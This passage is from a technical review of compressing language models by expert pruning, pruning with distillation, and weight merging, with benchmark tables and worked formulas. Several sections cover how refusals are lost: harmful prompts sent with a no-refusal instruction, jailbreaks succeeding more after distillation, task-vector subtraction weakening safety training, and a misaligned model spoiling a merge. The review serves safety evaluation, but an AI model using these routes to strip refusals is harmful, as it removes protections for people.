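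For example, let expert $i$ output 10 and expert $j$ output 0. The router gives $i$ a weight of 0.8 on one token and 0.2 on another, with the rest going to $j$, so the layer should output 8 and then 2. An even mixture of the two experts outputs 5 both times, which is off by 3 each time. Deleting $j$ gives 10 both times, which is off by 2 and then 8. Deletion does worse here, and Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is always better. But deletion has the advantages that it doesn't affect tokens that never used $j$ in that layer, and that the router still weights every remaining expert separately. They expect this to matter most in models with many experts per layer, each making a small contribution.

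### Benchmark results

Lasby and colleagues tested seven models, from 21 billion to about a trillion parameters, after removing 25 or 50 per cent of the experts in each layer. The damage was uneven, as the results for REAP on Qwen3-30B and on Kimi-K2, the largest model, show.

| Test (score from 0 to 1) | Parent | 25% removed | 50% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, programming | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.541 |
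| Qwen3-30B, mathematics | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-30B, creative writing | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 0.721 | 0.665 | 0.503 |
| Kimi-K2, programming | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Kimi-K2, tool use over several turns | 0.355 | 0.263 | 0.164 |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.643 |

With half as many experts in Qwen3-30B, the better of two merging methods scored only 0.397 on programming. But the best merged model beat REAP on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.542. This probably explains the earlier conclusion that merging was better.

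Mathematics scores held up here while multiple-choice knowledge scores fell, nearly the reverse of what happened when Dhoka and colleagues removed layers. But the table's Qwen3-30B scores come from more than one pruned version of the model, because the researchers calibrated on code before testing programming, on mathematics before testing mathematics, and on stories before testing writing. Kimi-K2's score for tool use over several turns fell by more than half, even though its calibration text included examples of function calls.

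### Production tasks in many languages

In November 2026, two researchers at the web-hosting company Hostinger tested REAP on the company's own work. Their paper, *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026), compared REAP with REAM, a newer method that merges experts into the ones REAP scores highest. They used five tasks with 2,000 examples each, in 17 to 35 languages per task, and calibrated on the company's conversations. The table shows the changes for Qwen3-30B, in points.

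| Task | Parent's score | REAP 25% | REAP 50% | REAM 25% | REAM 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting colours and fonts in website requests | 98.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Extracting brand names | 64.8 | +3.9 | +4.2 | −0.3 | +5.9 |
| Categorizing products | 81.7 | −1.0 | −6.7 | −5.0 | −10.4 |
| Describing a domain name | 93.5 | −13.0 | −22.2 | −31.1 | −30.1 |
| Writing email templates | 70.2 | +0.9 | −25.0 | −29.3 | −45.1 |

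Removing a quarter of the experts with REAP caused almost no loss outside text generation, and even the email template scores stayed close to the original. Removing half lowered scores by 22.2 points on domain descriptions and 25.0 on templates. A second model, Nemotron, was more fragile and also lost 21.1 points on brand names with half its experts removed. Across both models, REAP beat REAM in 16 of 20 comparisons and lost 2. REAM does not add up the router's weights, so Lasby and colleagues' error formula doesn't apply to it, and its poor results must have another cause.

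Removing experts mostly damaged the format of the email templates. A template scored zero if it failed any of five checks, such as being readable by other software or fitting on a phone screen. With half the experts removed, the share passing every check fell from 88.7 to 59.2 per cent, but the average score of those that passed fell only from 79.2 to 76.5. The pruned model kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens in 102 of 2,000 cases, compared with 6 for the parent.

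The 25-point loss also depends on how the researchers scored the templates. They relaxed two of the checks because the parent model often left out the outer wrapper of a web page. Under the company's original rules, the parent scored 26.1 and the model with half its experts scored 37.7, so the pruning would have counted as an improvement.

The domain descriptions failed differently. The English instructions asked for a description in the requested language, opening with the equivalent of "This domain is". The pruned models often left the opening in English and then switched, as in "This dominio es". With half the experts removed, the pass rate fell from 98.2 to 96.8 per cent for English descriptions and from 92.6 to 66.0 per cent for other languages. Part of this gap comes from the task, because English answers can't fail by leaving the opening untranslated. But 6.7 per cent of the non-English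 descriptions were also entirely in the wrong language, nearly always English, up from 0.2 per cent before pruning.

A pruned model can keep nearly the same average score as the original model while changing many of its answers. After the 25 per cent cut, the product categorization score was one point lower, but the pruned model chose the same category as the original for only 78 per cent of products.

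### Models that spread tokens evenly

REAP assumes that some experts matter less than others. But developers often train the router to spread tokens evenly across experts, so that no hardware sits idle. OpenAI balanced gpt-oss-20b unusually strongly, and each of the 32 experts in a layer receives about 3.1 per cent of the tokens. Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* that an expert's share still varies by subject. An expert might receive 3.8 per cent of the tokens in mathematics and 2.4 per cent in code, but a score averaged over all subjects makes it look like every other expert.

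They removed a quarter of the experts in several ways, including at random and with their own method, MESA. MESA repeatedly raises the scores of the experts used for whichever subject is losing most.

| gpt-oss-20b | Competition mathematics (%) | Graduate-level science (%) | School mathematics (%) | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 76.7 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 126 |
| REAP | 73.3 | 47.7 | 89.3 | 145 |
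| MESA | 63.3 | 65.5 | 92.9 | 107 |
| Random deletion | 33.3 | 49.8 | 78.5 | 41 |

REAP preserved the model's mathematical ability but did no better on science than deleting experts at random. Random deletion gave lower (better) perplexity, so engineers relying on perplexity, which is often used as a quick check on pruned models, would have chosen random deletion over REAP.

On Mixtral, which routes tokens less evenly among its experts, perplexity rose with pruning as expected. REAP kept 98 per cent of Mixtral's average accuracy, while MESA kept only 63 per cent. However, evenly spread routing can't fully explain REAP's losses. Gemma 4's routing is uneven by the researchers' own measure, yet REAP cut its competition mathematics score from 75.6 to 35.6 per cent.

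Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, as *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also concludes. In an extreme case reported in *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning*, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, removed half the experts from two models using the same chat text for calibration. Qwen3-30B kept 99.8 per cent of its school mathematics score, but the smaller Moonlight kept 17 per cent.

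### What the calibration text leaves out

An expert can look useless just because the calibration text contains nothing it is good at. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, the pruned models' programming scores collapsed, and some models scored zero because they no longer wrote coherently. By contrast, *OMP-MoE* (2026) used a related method with mathematical text to remove half of Qwen3-30B's experts, and the model's school mathematics score went from 0.891 to 0.898. However, *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examined models specialized for biomedicine by pruning and found that their usefulness and factual reliability fell rapidly on general questions.

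Evidence is mixed on whether calibrating in English harms performance in other languages. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) calibrated gpt-oss-20b on English alone, and it still performed well in seven languages. Rasymas and Kvedaras found in earlier work that English calibration weakened performance in Lithuanian. In their Hostinger study, at least 68 per cent of the calibration text was English, which may have contributed to the untranslated openings, but they could not separate this from other causes.

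Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary calibration text, so REAP could delete experts that matter mainly for refusing them. This is inferred from the formula and has not been tested. Suppose an expert contributes 1 on ordinary tokens and 8 on tokens from harmful prompts, and REAP deletes experts that score below 1.5. Without harmful prompts in the calibration text, the expert scores 1 and is deleted. If one in a hundred of its tokens comes from a harmful prompt, it scores (99 × 1 + 8)/100 = 1.07 and is still deleted. REAP protects specialist experts only if the router seldom uses them for anything else. It could also delete experts that help to write harmful answers, for the same reason, so refusals could become rarer or more common.

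### Refusal tests

No one seems to have published refusal rates for both a REAP-pruned model and its parent. The closest study, *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026), compressed two mixture-of-experts models while varying the proportion of safety data. The effect of removing or merging experts on fairness and safety depended heavily on that proportion, and merging gave the most unstable results. These results fit the inference about harmful prompts but do not show which experts were responsible.

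Other papers report a "safety" score that has little to do with refusals. The score in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) combines tests of gender bias, popular misconceptions and moral judgement, run after a short round of retraining. REAP at 25 per cent lowered gpt-oss-20b's score from 58.2 to 57.5. Deleting experts at random raised it to 58.7, even though the model got worse in every other area tested. A steady score of this kind is therefore very weak evidence that a pruned model is safe.

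Better refusal data exist for a related shortcut, which keeps every expert in memory but uses fewer for each token. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models, using about two thirds of the normal number of experts per token. They sent 472 harmful requests with an added instruction not to refuse. The share that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully rose from 46.6 to 65.0 per cent, and two other models also became significantly less safe, by 9.5 and 6.6 points. Accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell by less than two points in all three. Moonlight and a version of Qwen3-30B became safer, so the direction of the change in safety is no easier to predict than with pruned dense models.

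Most of the change arose while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues largely removed the change by running all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switching to fewer. An operator can't do this with a REAP-pruned model because the pruned experts have been deleted.

Adjusting a compressed mixture-of-experts model can recover lost abilities, as healing does after layer pruning. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) found that this can restore hazardous knowledge as well as useful skills.

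## Minitron and Ministral 3: pruning a model and then retraining it

Dhoka and colleagues repaired their pruned models with a few million tokens of training. Companies that prune models for release use far more. NVIDIA retrained its first pruned models on about 94 billion tokens each, and Mistral AI trained its own on one to three trillion. Pruning lets them produce models in several sizes while training only the largest from scratch. After so much retraining, testing the parent may reveal little about the smaller model, depending on where its behaviour comes from.

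### Scoring and cutting

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues cut Nemotron-4 15B, an NVIDIA model with 15.6 billion parameters, to about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They called the resulting models Minitron.

They first ran 1,024 text samples through the parent and scored its parts by how strongly they responded. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_{b,s,i}$ on token $s$ of text $b$, and each text has $S$ tokens, the neuron's score is

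$$F_i = \sqrt{\sum_b \Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s |a_{b,s,i}|\Big)^2}$$

For example, a neuron whose activations have an average size of 3 in one text and 4 in another scores √(9 + 16) = 5. Without the absolute value, a neuron that gives 4 on one token and −4 on the next would average zero and look unimportant. Attention heads and channels (single positions in the vector that passes between layers) get similar scores. To score whole layers, the researchers removed one layer at a time and measured the rise in perplexity, or used Block Influence.

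They then deleted the lowest-scoring parts. Both Minitron models keep all 32 layers but are narrower. The vector for each token shrinks from 6,144 numbers to 4,096 in the 8B model and 3,072 in the 4B model. A probe trained on the parent model's internal states can't run on these models without changes, because its input must be 6,144 numbers long.

To choose the exact shape, the researchers listed 15 candidates for the larger model and 18 for the smaller, and retrained each on 1.8 billion tokens. The ranking kept changing for about the first 300 training steps, so they could not pick the best candidate right after pruning.

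### Retraining by imitation

Next comes distillation, with the parent as the teacher. At each position in a text, the parent gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the pruned model, the student, gives it $q(v)$. Training reduces the difference between them:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the parent gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. The loss is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text, while distillation also uses the parent's probabilities for all the alternatives.

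Muralidharan and colleagues compared four ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model, using the same amount of computation for each. Distillation trains on fewer tokens because the parent model has to process the text too.

| Starting weights | Training | Tokens (billions) | HellaSwag (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Ordinary | 150 | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Cut from the 15B parent | Ordinary | 150 | 50.9 | 24.6 |
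| Cut from the 15B parent | Distillation | 100 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Cut from Minitron 8B | Distillation | 100 | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Without distillation from the parent model, the weights that remained after pruning gave almost no benefit on MMLU, where guessing scores 25. But distillation also worked much better on those weights than on random ones. In a shorter test with an 8B model, distillation reduced the loss to 0.37 when it started from a pruned model and only to 2.34 when it started from random weights.

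The retraining text matters as well. The released Minitron 4B scored 58.6 on MMLU after 94 billion tokens, far above anything in the table. The most likely reasons are that NVIDIA pruned it from a later version of the parent model and added a more carefully chosen set of texts to the retraining data.

### What the saving amounts to

Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for its parent. NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3 8B, trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. Minitron's 94 billion tokens are a fortieth of that, but the saving on the whole family is much smaller because somebody still has to train the parent. Muralidharan and colleagues put the relative cost of a training step at 4.4 for the 15B model, 2.5 for the 8B and 1.2 for the 4B. Training all three from scratch, compared with training one and pruning twice, gives

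$$\frac{4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2}{4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40} \approx 1.8$$

The calculation leaves out the parent's work as a teacher, which would lower the figure only slightly.

A developer who downloads someone else's parent model avoids nearly all of the training. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a second NVIDIA project that did this, cutting Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo to 8.4 billion. NVIDIA didn't have either model's original training data, and a parent is a worse teacher on unfamiliar text. It therefore trained each parent on about 100 billion tokens of its own text before using it as a teacher, so the teacher was also an altered model. Distillation took a further 94 billion tokens for the Llama models and 380 billion for the Mistral one.

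The Minitron researchers made two versions of the smaller Llama, one narrower and one with 16 of the 32 layers removed. Before either was trained as an assistant, the narrow version scored 41.2 per cent on school mathematics and the shallow one 16.8. After identical fine-tuning, they scored 79.8 and 71.1. The fine-tuning closed most of a gap that an evaluator might have taken for a lasting effect of the pruning.

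### Ministral 3: prune, distil, repeat

Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, describe how Mistral AI made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion. They call the method Cascade Distillation:

1. Prune the 24B base model to 14B.
2. Train the 14B model to imitate Mistral Small 3.1 on texts of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Copy the result. Train one copy on texts of up to 262,144 tokens and release it as the 14B base model.
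4. Prune the other copy to 8B and repeat the process, then do the same for 3B.

The 3B model is therefore the result of three rounds of pruning, each followed by long training. The teacher is Mistral Small 3.1 every time, so the 3B model never learns from the 8B model's outputs.

Mistral scores a layer by how much longer the internal vector is when it leaves the layer than when it enters. Block Influence ignores length, so a layer that only lengthens the vector gets a high score from Mistral but zero from Block Influence. Mistral narrows the model by rotating the internal vectors so that most of their variation falls in a few directions, then dropping the other directions. After the rotation, the remaining positions in the vector no longer represent what they did in the parent model.

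| Test of base models (%) | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Factual knowledge declined steadily as the models got smaller, but all three beat their parent on written mathematics, the skill that collapsed when Dhoka and colleagues removed layers. The pruned Mistral NeMo also beat its teacher at programming, scoring 36.2 per cent on HumanEval against the teacher's 23.8. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the smaller model will score no higher than its parent.

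The mathematics result may also indicate which version of Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher. Liu and colleagues do not state plainly which version they used for the released models. In an experiment with the 3B model, though, an instruction-trained teacher gave better results in mathematics and code than a base teacher, even in this early stage. An instruction-trained teacher would explain the gains, but so would new training text with more mathematics in it.

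### Families made since

NVIDIA's partners have applied the Minitron method to other models. In *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026) cut a Polish model from 11.0 to 7.35 billion parameters by removing 10 of its 50 layers and narrowing the feed-forward parts. Distilling each candidate took two to three days on 16 GPUs. The finished assistant kept about 90 per cent of its parent's performance overall, but only 81 per cent in translation.

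NVIDIA has moved to a different design, in which one file contains models of several sizes. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes a family made from a 12B parent with 110 billion tokens of training. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, extended the method to Nemotron Nano v3, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They trained 23B and 12B models inside it, using 160 billion tokens. Each smaller model uses a subset of the larger one's weights, so a user can extract it without further training.

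These parents were finished reasoning models, unlike the parents of Minitron and Ministral 3. Muralidharan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pruning an already aligned model might work if developers retrained it on part of its alignment data.

Sharing weights complicates vetting in a way that ordinary pruning doesn't, because training the small models also changes the full-size one. When Taghibakhshi and colleagues gave all three sizes equal attention in the long-text stage, the 30B model got worse, and they had to favour it to prevent this. The 30B model in the new file therefore differs from the one that was tested before.

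Users can also switch sizes partway through an answer. The researchers got the best balance of speed and accuracy when a smaller model did the reasoning and a larger one wrote the reply. Three sizes allow nine pairings of reasoning model and writing model. Someone who measured refusals with the 30B model in both roles would not know how often the system refuses when the 12B model does the reasoning.

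### Where the smaller model's behaviour comes from

| Family | Pruned parent | Teacher during retraining | Later training as an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minitron | Base | The parent | NVIDIA's own fine-tuning |
| Ministral 3 | Base | Mistral Small 3.1, version unclear | Distillation from Mistral Medium 3, then preference training |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | Base | The parent | The same stages as the parent's assistant version |
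| Star Elastic | Finished reasoning model | A frozen copy of the parent | None described after the distillation |

In the first three families, the surviving weights come from a model with little safety training. They carry knowledge from the parent, including any hazardous knowledge, but the parent rarely refused harmful requests. A base model used as the teacher adds few refusals, because it responds to a harmful request by predicting how the text would probably continue, which may well be with an answer.

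Refusals in these families must therefore come mostly from the later training. For the Ministral 3 assistants, Mistral first fine-tuned each base model to imitate Mistral Medium 3, a larger model from outside the family. It then had each model write pairs of answers and used a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people would prefer, to choose between them. Mistral trained the reasoning versions separately, also starting from the base models. So two assistants of the same size can have different training in when to refuse.

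A refusal rate for the assistant version of Mistral Small 3.1 would be very little evidence of how any Ministral 3 assistant behaves, because they share a base model but neither descends from the other. Reusing the parent model's results is slightly easier to justify for Bielik, because Kinas and colleagues repeated the parent's fine-tuning stages on the smaller model. But the same fine-tuning may have a different effect on a network with a third fewer parameters.

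Star Elastic is the only one of the four whose parent had substantial assistant training. Its retraining could preserve or erode the parent's refusals. The published comparison of model sizes covers mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following, and none of these would show whether the refusals survived.

### Safety tests of the smaller models

The developers published many capability scores and almost nothing about refusals. Sreenivas and colleagues tested their assistants on conversation, mathematics, code, instruction following and tool use. Kinas and colleagues write that preference training greatly reduced harmful content in Bielik-Minitron-7B, but their summary of results includes no measurement of this reduction.

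Mistral AI reported no safety tests for any size of the model in the *Ministral 3* report, the model card *Ministral 3 14B Instruct 2512* or the announcement *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Nor did it cite tests of the parent model in their place. The announcement refers customers to further technical documentation, so the company may have run tests that it did not publish in these three sources.

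European rules did produce one more document, Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for the 3B model. It names Mistral Small 3.1 as a model the 3B depends on, and lists Small 3.1 and Medium 3 among the sources of its synthetic training data. It also mentions safety classifiers that remove illegal content from the training text. This is useful evidence about what went into the model, but it does not show how the model answers a harmful request. The summary puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, while the report gives one to three trillion. The larger figure might include the parent's training, since the model was built from the parent's weights, but Mistral doesn't explain it.

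*Hannibal Mistral*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small outside test in which the 8B assistant refused 77 per cent of 30 harmful prompts. The 3B and 14B models did about as badly. With so few prompts, the true rate for the 8B model could be from about 59 to 89 per cent. The post gives no figure for the parent model, Mistral Small 3.1, so it can't show whether the weakness came from there.

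In its model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta relied on tests of a larger model to judge whether its 1B and 3B models could carry out ransomware attacks on their own. It wrote that it broadly believed its tests of Llama 3.1 405B also applied to them, because they were smaller and less capable. This argument is reasonable for a dangerous ability when the gap is that large. It would be much weaker for a 14B model cut from a 24B one, given that Ministral 3 14B beat its parent by 12 points in mathematics. It doesn't work for refusals at all, since a less capable model can easily refuse less.

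### Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

There is good evidence that a teacher's outputs can pass on its behavior as well as its skills. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned students on outputs from two versions of Mistral Medium 3, one with preference training and one without. Students of the preference-trained version always scored substantially higher on general benchmarks, and they still scored higher after preference training of their own. However, the benchmarks did not include refusals.

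The Qwen model that Dhoka and colleagues healed is more direct evidence, because it learned to refuse unsafe prompts, and many harmless ones, from its parent's answers.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses this kind of inheritance to repair a model that has lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning. This model, the student, learns from two teachers. It imitates the original, safe model on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks, so that it keeps whatever useful skill the fine-tuning added. The method needs both teachers because the student learns each one's behaviour only on the prompts where it imitates that teacher.

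The same fact is the main reason to doubt that distillation on ordinary text preserves refusals. The loss compares teacher and student only on the texts in the training set. If none of them contains a harmful request, a student that has stopped refusing can still match its teacher perfectly on those texts. But a large training set may contain more harmful requests than one would expect. If one token in 10,000 came from a passage containing such a request, 94 billion tokens would include 9.4 million tokens from these passages, about twice as many as Dhoka and colleagues' largest healing run used for all skills together. Developers who want refusals to survive could check how many harmful requests the training set contains and add some.

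*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on benign tasks weakened refusals in safety-trained students from several model families. The main cause was the student's chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Safety consistently fell when the student's text had these markers, but students lost little safety when only the teacher's text had them. Even a teacher that refuses perfectly does not prevent this, because the damage does not come from the teacher's outputs.

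Adding harmful prompts is not always enough, either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training models on a strong teacher's answers to make them resist jailbreaks in many languages. Jailbreaks succeeded more often afterwards. The researchers blame borderline examples in the data, teacher weaknesses that became worse in the students, and forgetting of earlier safety training. Cleaning the data reduced the damage, and two of the models became safer than they were originally, although their reasoning was still worse.

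The students in both studies could already refuse before distillation began, so the results are a warning mainly for families like Star Elastic, which start from a finished assistant and could lose its refusals. For Minitron and Ministral 3, a poor refusal rate would more likely come from the later fine-tuning.

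## Merging the weights of several models: gains, and what happens to refusals

A merged model has two or more parents, whereas a pruned or enlarged model has one. Even if every parent was vetted, that vetting may not carry over to the merged model, although all its weights are mixtures of theirs. The question comes up often because merging takes little time and computation. Song and Zheng report that merged models have made up a notable share of the top entries on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

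### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

The simplest merge takes the average of $N$ models, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, averaging them gives 0.4. Engineers can also give some models a larger share of the average.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, works with the changes that fine-tuning made. If $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_i$ a fine-tuned version of it, the difference between them is a task vector, $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$. The merge adds scaled task vectors to the pretrained model:

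$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\tau_i$$

When every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/N$, this is the plain average again. With other values, an engineer can add two task vectors at full strength, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour. Song and Zheng point out that subtraction can weaken safety training as well as toxic language. But scaling has limits. When *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* applied a model's instruction tuning at 1.1 times its original strength, the model scored 75.4 per cent on following instructions, compared with 10.3 per cent at twice the original strength.

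Task vectors can also cancel each other out, if one model raised a weight and another lowered it. TIES, a method from Yadav and colleagues, deals with this in three steps. It trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero, which leaves $\hat\tau_i$. For each weight $j$ it then picks a direction, up or down, according to which has the larger total change. Finally it averages only the changes that go in that direction:

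$$s_j = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \hat\tau_{i,j}\Big), \qquad \theta_j = \theta_{0,j} + \lambda \times \big(\text{average of the } \hat\tau_{i,j} \text{ with sign } s_j\big)$$

Suppose that trimming removes every change smaller than 2, and that λ is 1.

| | Change in model A | Change in model B | Change in model C | Plain average | TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First weight | +6 | +4 | −1 | +3 | +5 |
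| Second weight | +5 | −3 | −4 | −0.67 | −3.5 |

For the second weight, the changes in B and C outweigh the change in A, so TIES discards A's change. If that change helped make A refuse harmful requests, the merged model doesn't have it.

DARE, another common method, deletes most of each task vector at random and enlarges what is left to compensate. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, cover both methods with one general formula,

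$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(m_i \odot \tau_i),$$

where $m_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that says which changes to keep. None of these methods knows what a change is for. They choose by size, by direction or by chance.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Separately trained networks keep their hidden units in unrelated orders, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show how this can ruin a merge. Let relu(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes

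$$\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x) = x.$$

For x = 3 it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. Network B is the same network with its hidden units in the opposite order.

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Network B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Models A and B give the same correct output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a model that outputs 0 whatever the input.

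Suppose two people fine-tune A separately. One raises the first incoming weight from 1 to 1.1, and the other changes the second outgoing weight from −1 to −0.9. For x = 2, the two versions output 2.2 and 2, and the model with their averaged weights outputs 2.1. For x = −2, they output −2 and −1.8, and the averaged model outputs −1.9. Averaging gives a sensible result because fine-tuning made small changes and left each unit in its place.

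A shared parent doesn't guarantee this, though. According to Song and Zheng, models fine-tuned with very different learning rates can move so far apart that their average performs badly.

For networks without a common parent, engineers can match up the units before averaging, as optimal-transport up-scaling does for neighbouring layers. They look for the ordering $P$ of one network's units that brings its weights closest to the other's, by minimizing

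$$\lVert W_A - P\,W_B\rVert^2.$$

In the example, the incoming weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the squared distance is 2² + 2² = 8. Swapping B's units reduces it to 0, and the average of the two is then A. A layer with thousands of units has too many orderings to try one by one, but a standard procedure, the Hungarian method, can still find the best match. Real networks never match exactly. Even after matching, the numbers inside the averaged network can have the wrong typical size. Jordan and colleagues showed in 2023 that rescaling them removes much of the remaining damage.

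If the models share a common ancestor, the merged model is likely to still work as a language model. Shared ancestry is a much weaker guide to what the merged model will refuse, because that depends on how the models differ after fine-tuning.

### What developers gain

Averaging became popular through "model soups", which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022. Developers often fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the best version and throw the others away. A soup averages them instead. The uniform soup includes every version. The greedy soup starts with one and tries the others in turn, keeping a candidate $\theta_i$ only if the new average of $k+1$ models has a lower error $\mathcal{L}$ on held-out data:

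$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{k\,\theta_{\text{soup}} + \theta_i}{k+1}\right) < \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{soup}})$$

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, greedy soups were more accurate than both uniform soups and the individual models. They also did better on altered versions of the photographs.

These models had all learned the same task, but most current uses combine models with different skills. Song and Zheng describe merges that combine programming, mathematics and conversation, or that add a specialist's knowledge to a general assistant. In one comparison of six merging methods on medical models built from Mistral 7B, task arithmetic scored 45.8 per cent on a medical exam, and plain averaging was a dependable alternative that needed little compute. Another technique, the chat vector, takes the difference in weights between an English chat model and its English base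 and adds it to a version of the base that has been further trained in another language. The resulting model can converse in that language without having been fine-tuned to do so.

Some developers automate the search for a good way to merge models. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how the developers of MediPhi, a small clinical model, merged five specialist models into one. They tried task arithmetic, TIES and a related method, and used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the settings over 500 evaluations. Each evaluation measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had written about 12 medical topics. Because the search selected only for accuracy, it would not have penalized a merge that happened to weaken refusals.

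Merging models during development poses no special problem for vetting. Upstage averaged several versions of SOLAR before releasing it, so anyone who tests the released model is testing the merge. The problem arises when someone merges models after their developers have finished testing them.

### One badly behaved ingredient

Refusals can survive merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) took five models fine-tuned for different tasks from safety-trained parents and merged them in every possible pair. On average, the ten merges complied with almost none of the plainly worded harmful requests in a standard test set. This is reassuring for the most ordinary kind of merge, but the requests were easy to refuse. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may be easier to jailbreak than models that developers trained directly.

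The outcome is different if one of the merged models is unsafe. In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on misalignment along with expertise. A single misaligned model could dominate the merged model's safety behaviour, while the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks stayed much the same. To address this, they generated harmful prompts with suitable answers and chose the merging coefficients partly by how well the merged model did on them.

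Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 merges included an unsafe model, so their result is a reason to vet every model in a merge, but doesn't show that such vetting fails. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) overstates the result by citing it as showing that individually safe models can merge into an unsafe one.

Roy and colleagues' own experiments put numbers on the problem. They merged a safety-trained "anchor" with specialist models in five model families. For Llama 3 8B, they report these figures:

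| Model | Toxicity rate (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned base | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety anchor | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| Specialist 1 | 25.8 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Specialist 2 | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 17.6 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

The toxicity rates of the four original models average 18.6 per cent. The model made by taking a plain average of their weights scored 22.7 per cent, much closer to the specialists than to the anchor. It kept nearly all of the specialists' skill, so someone who looked only at the last two columns would have thought the merge a success.

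AlignMerge, Roy and colleagues' method, treats merging as a problem of finding the best move away from an already aligned model. If $\delta$ is the change to that model's weights and $\delta_k$ is the change that would turn it into specialist $k$, the method minimizes

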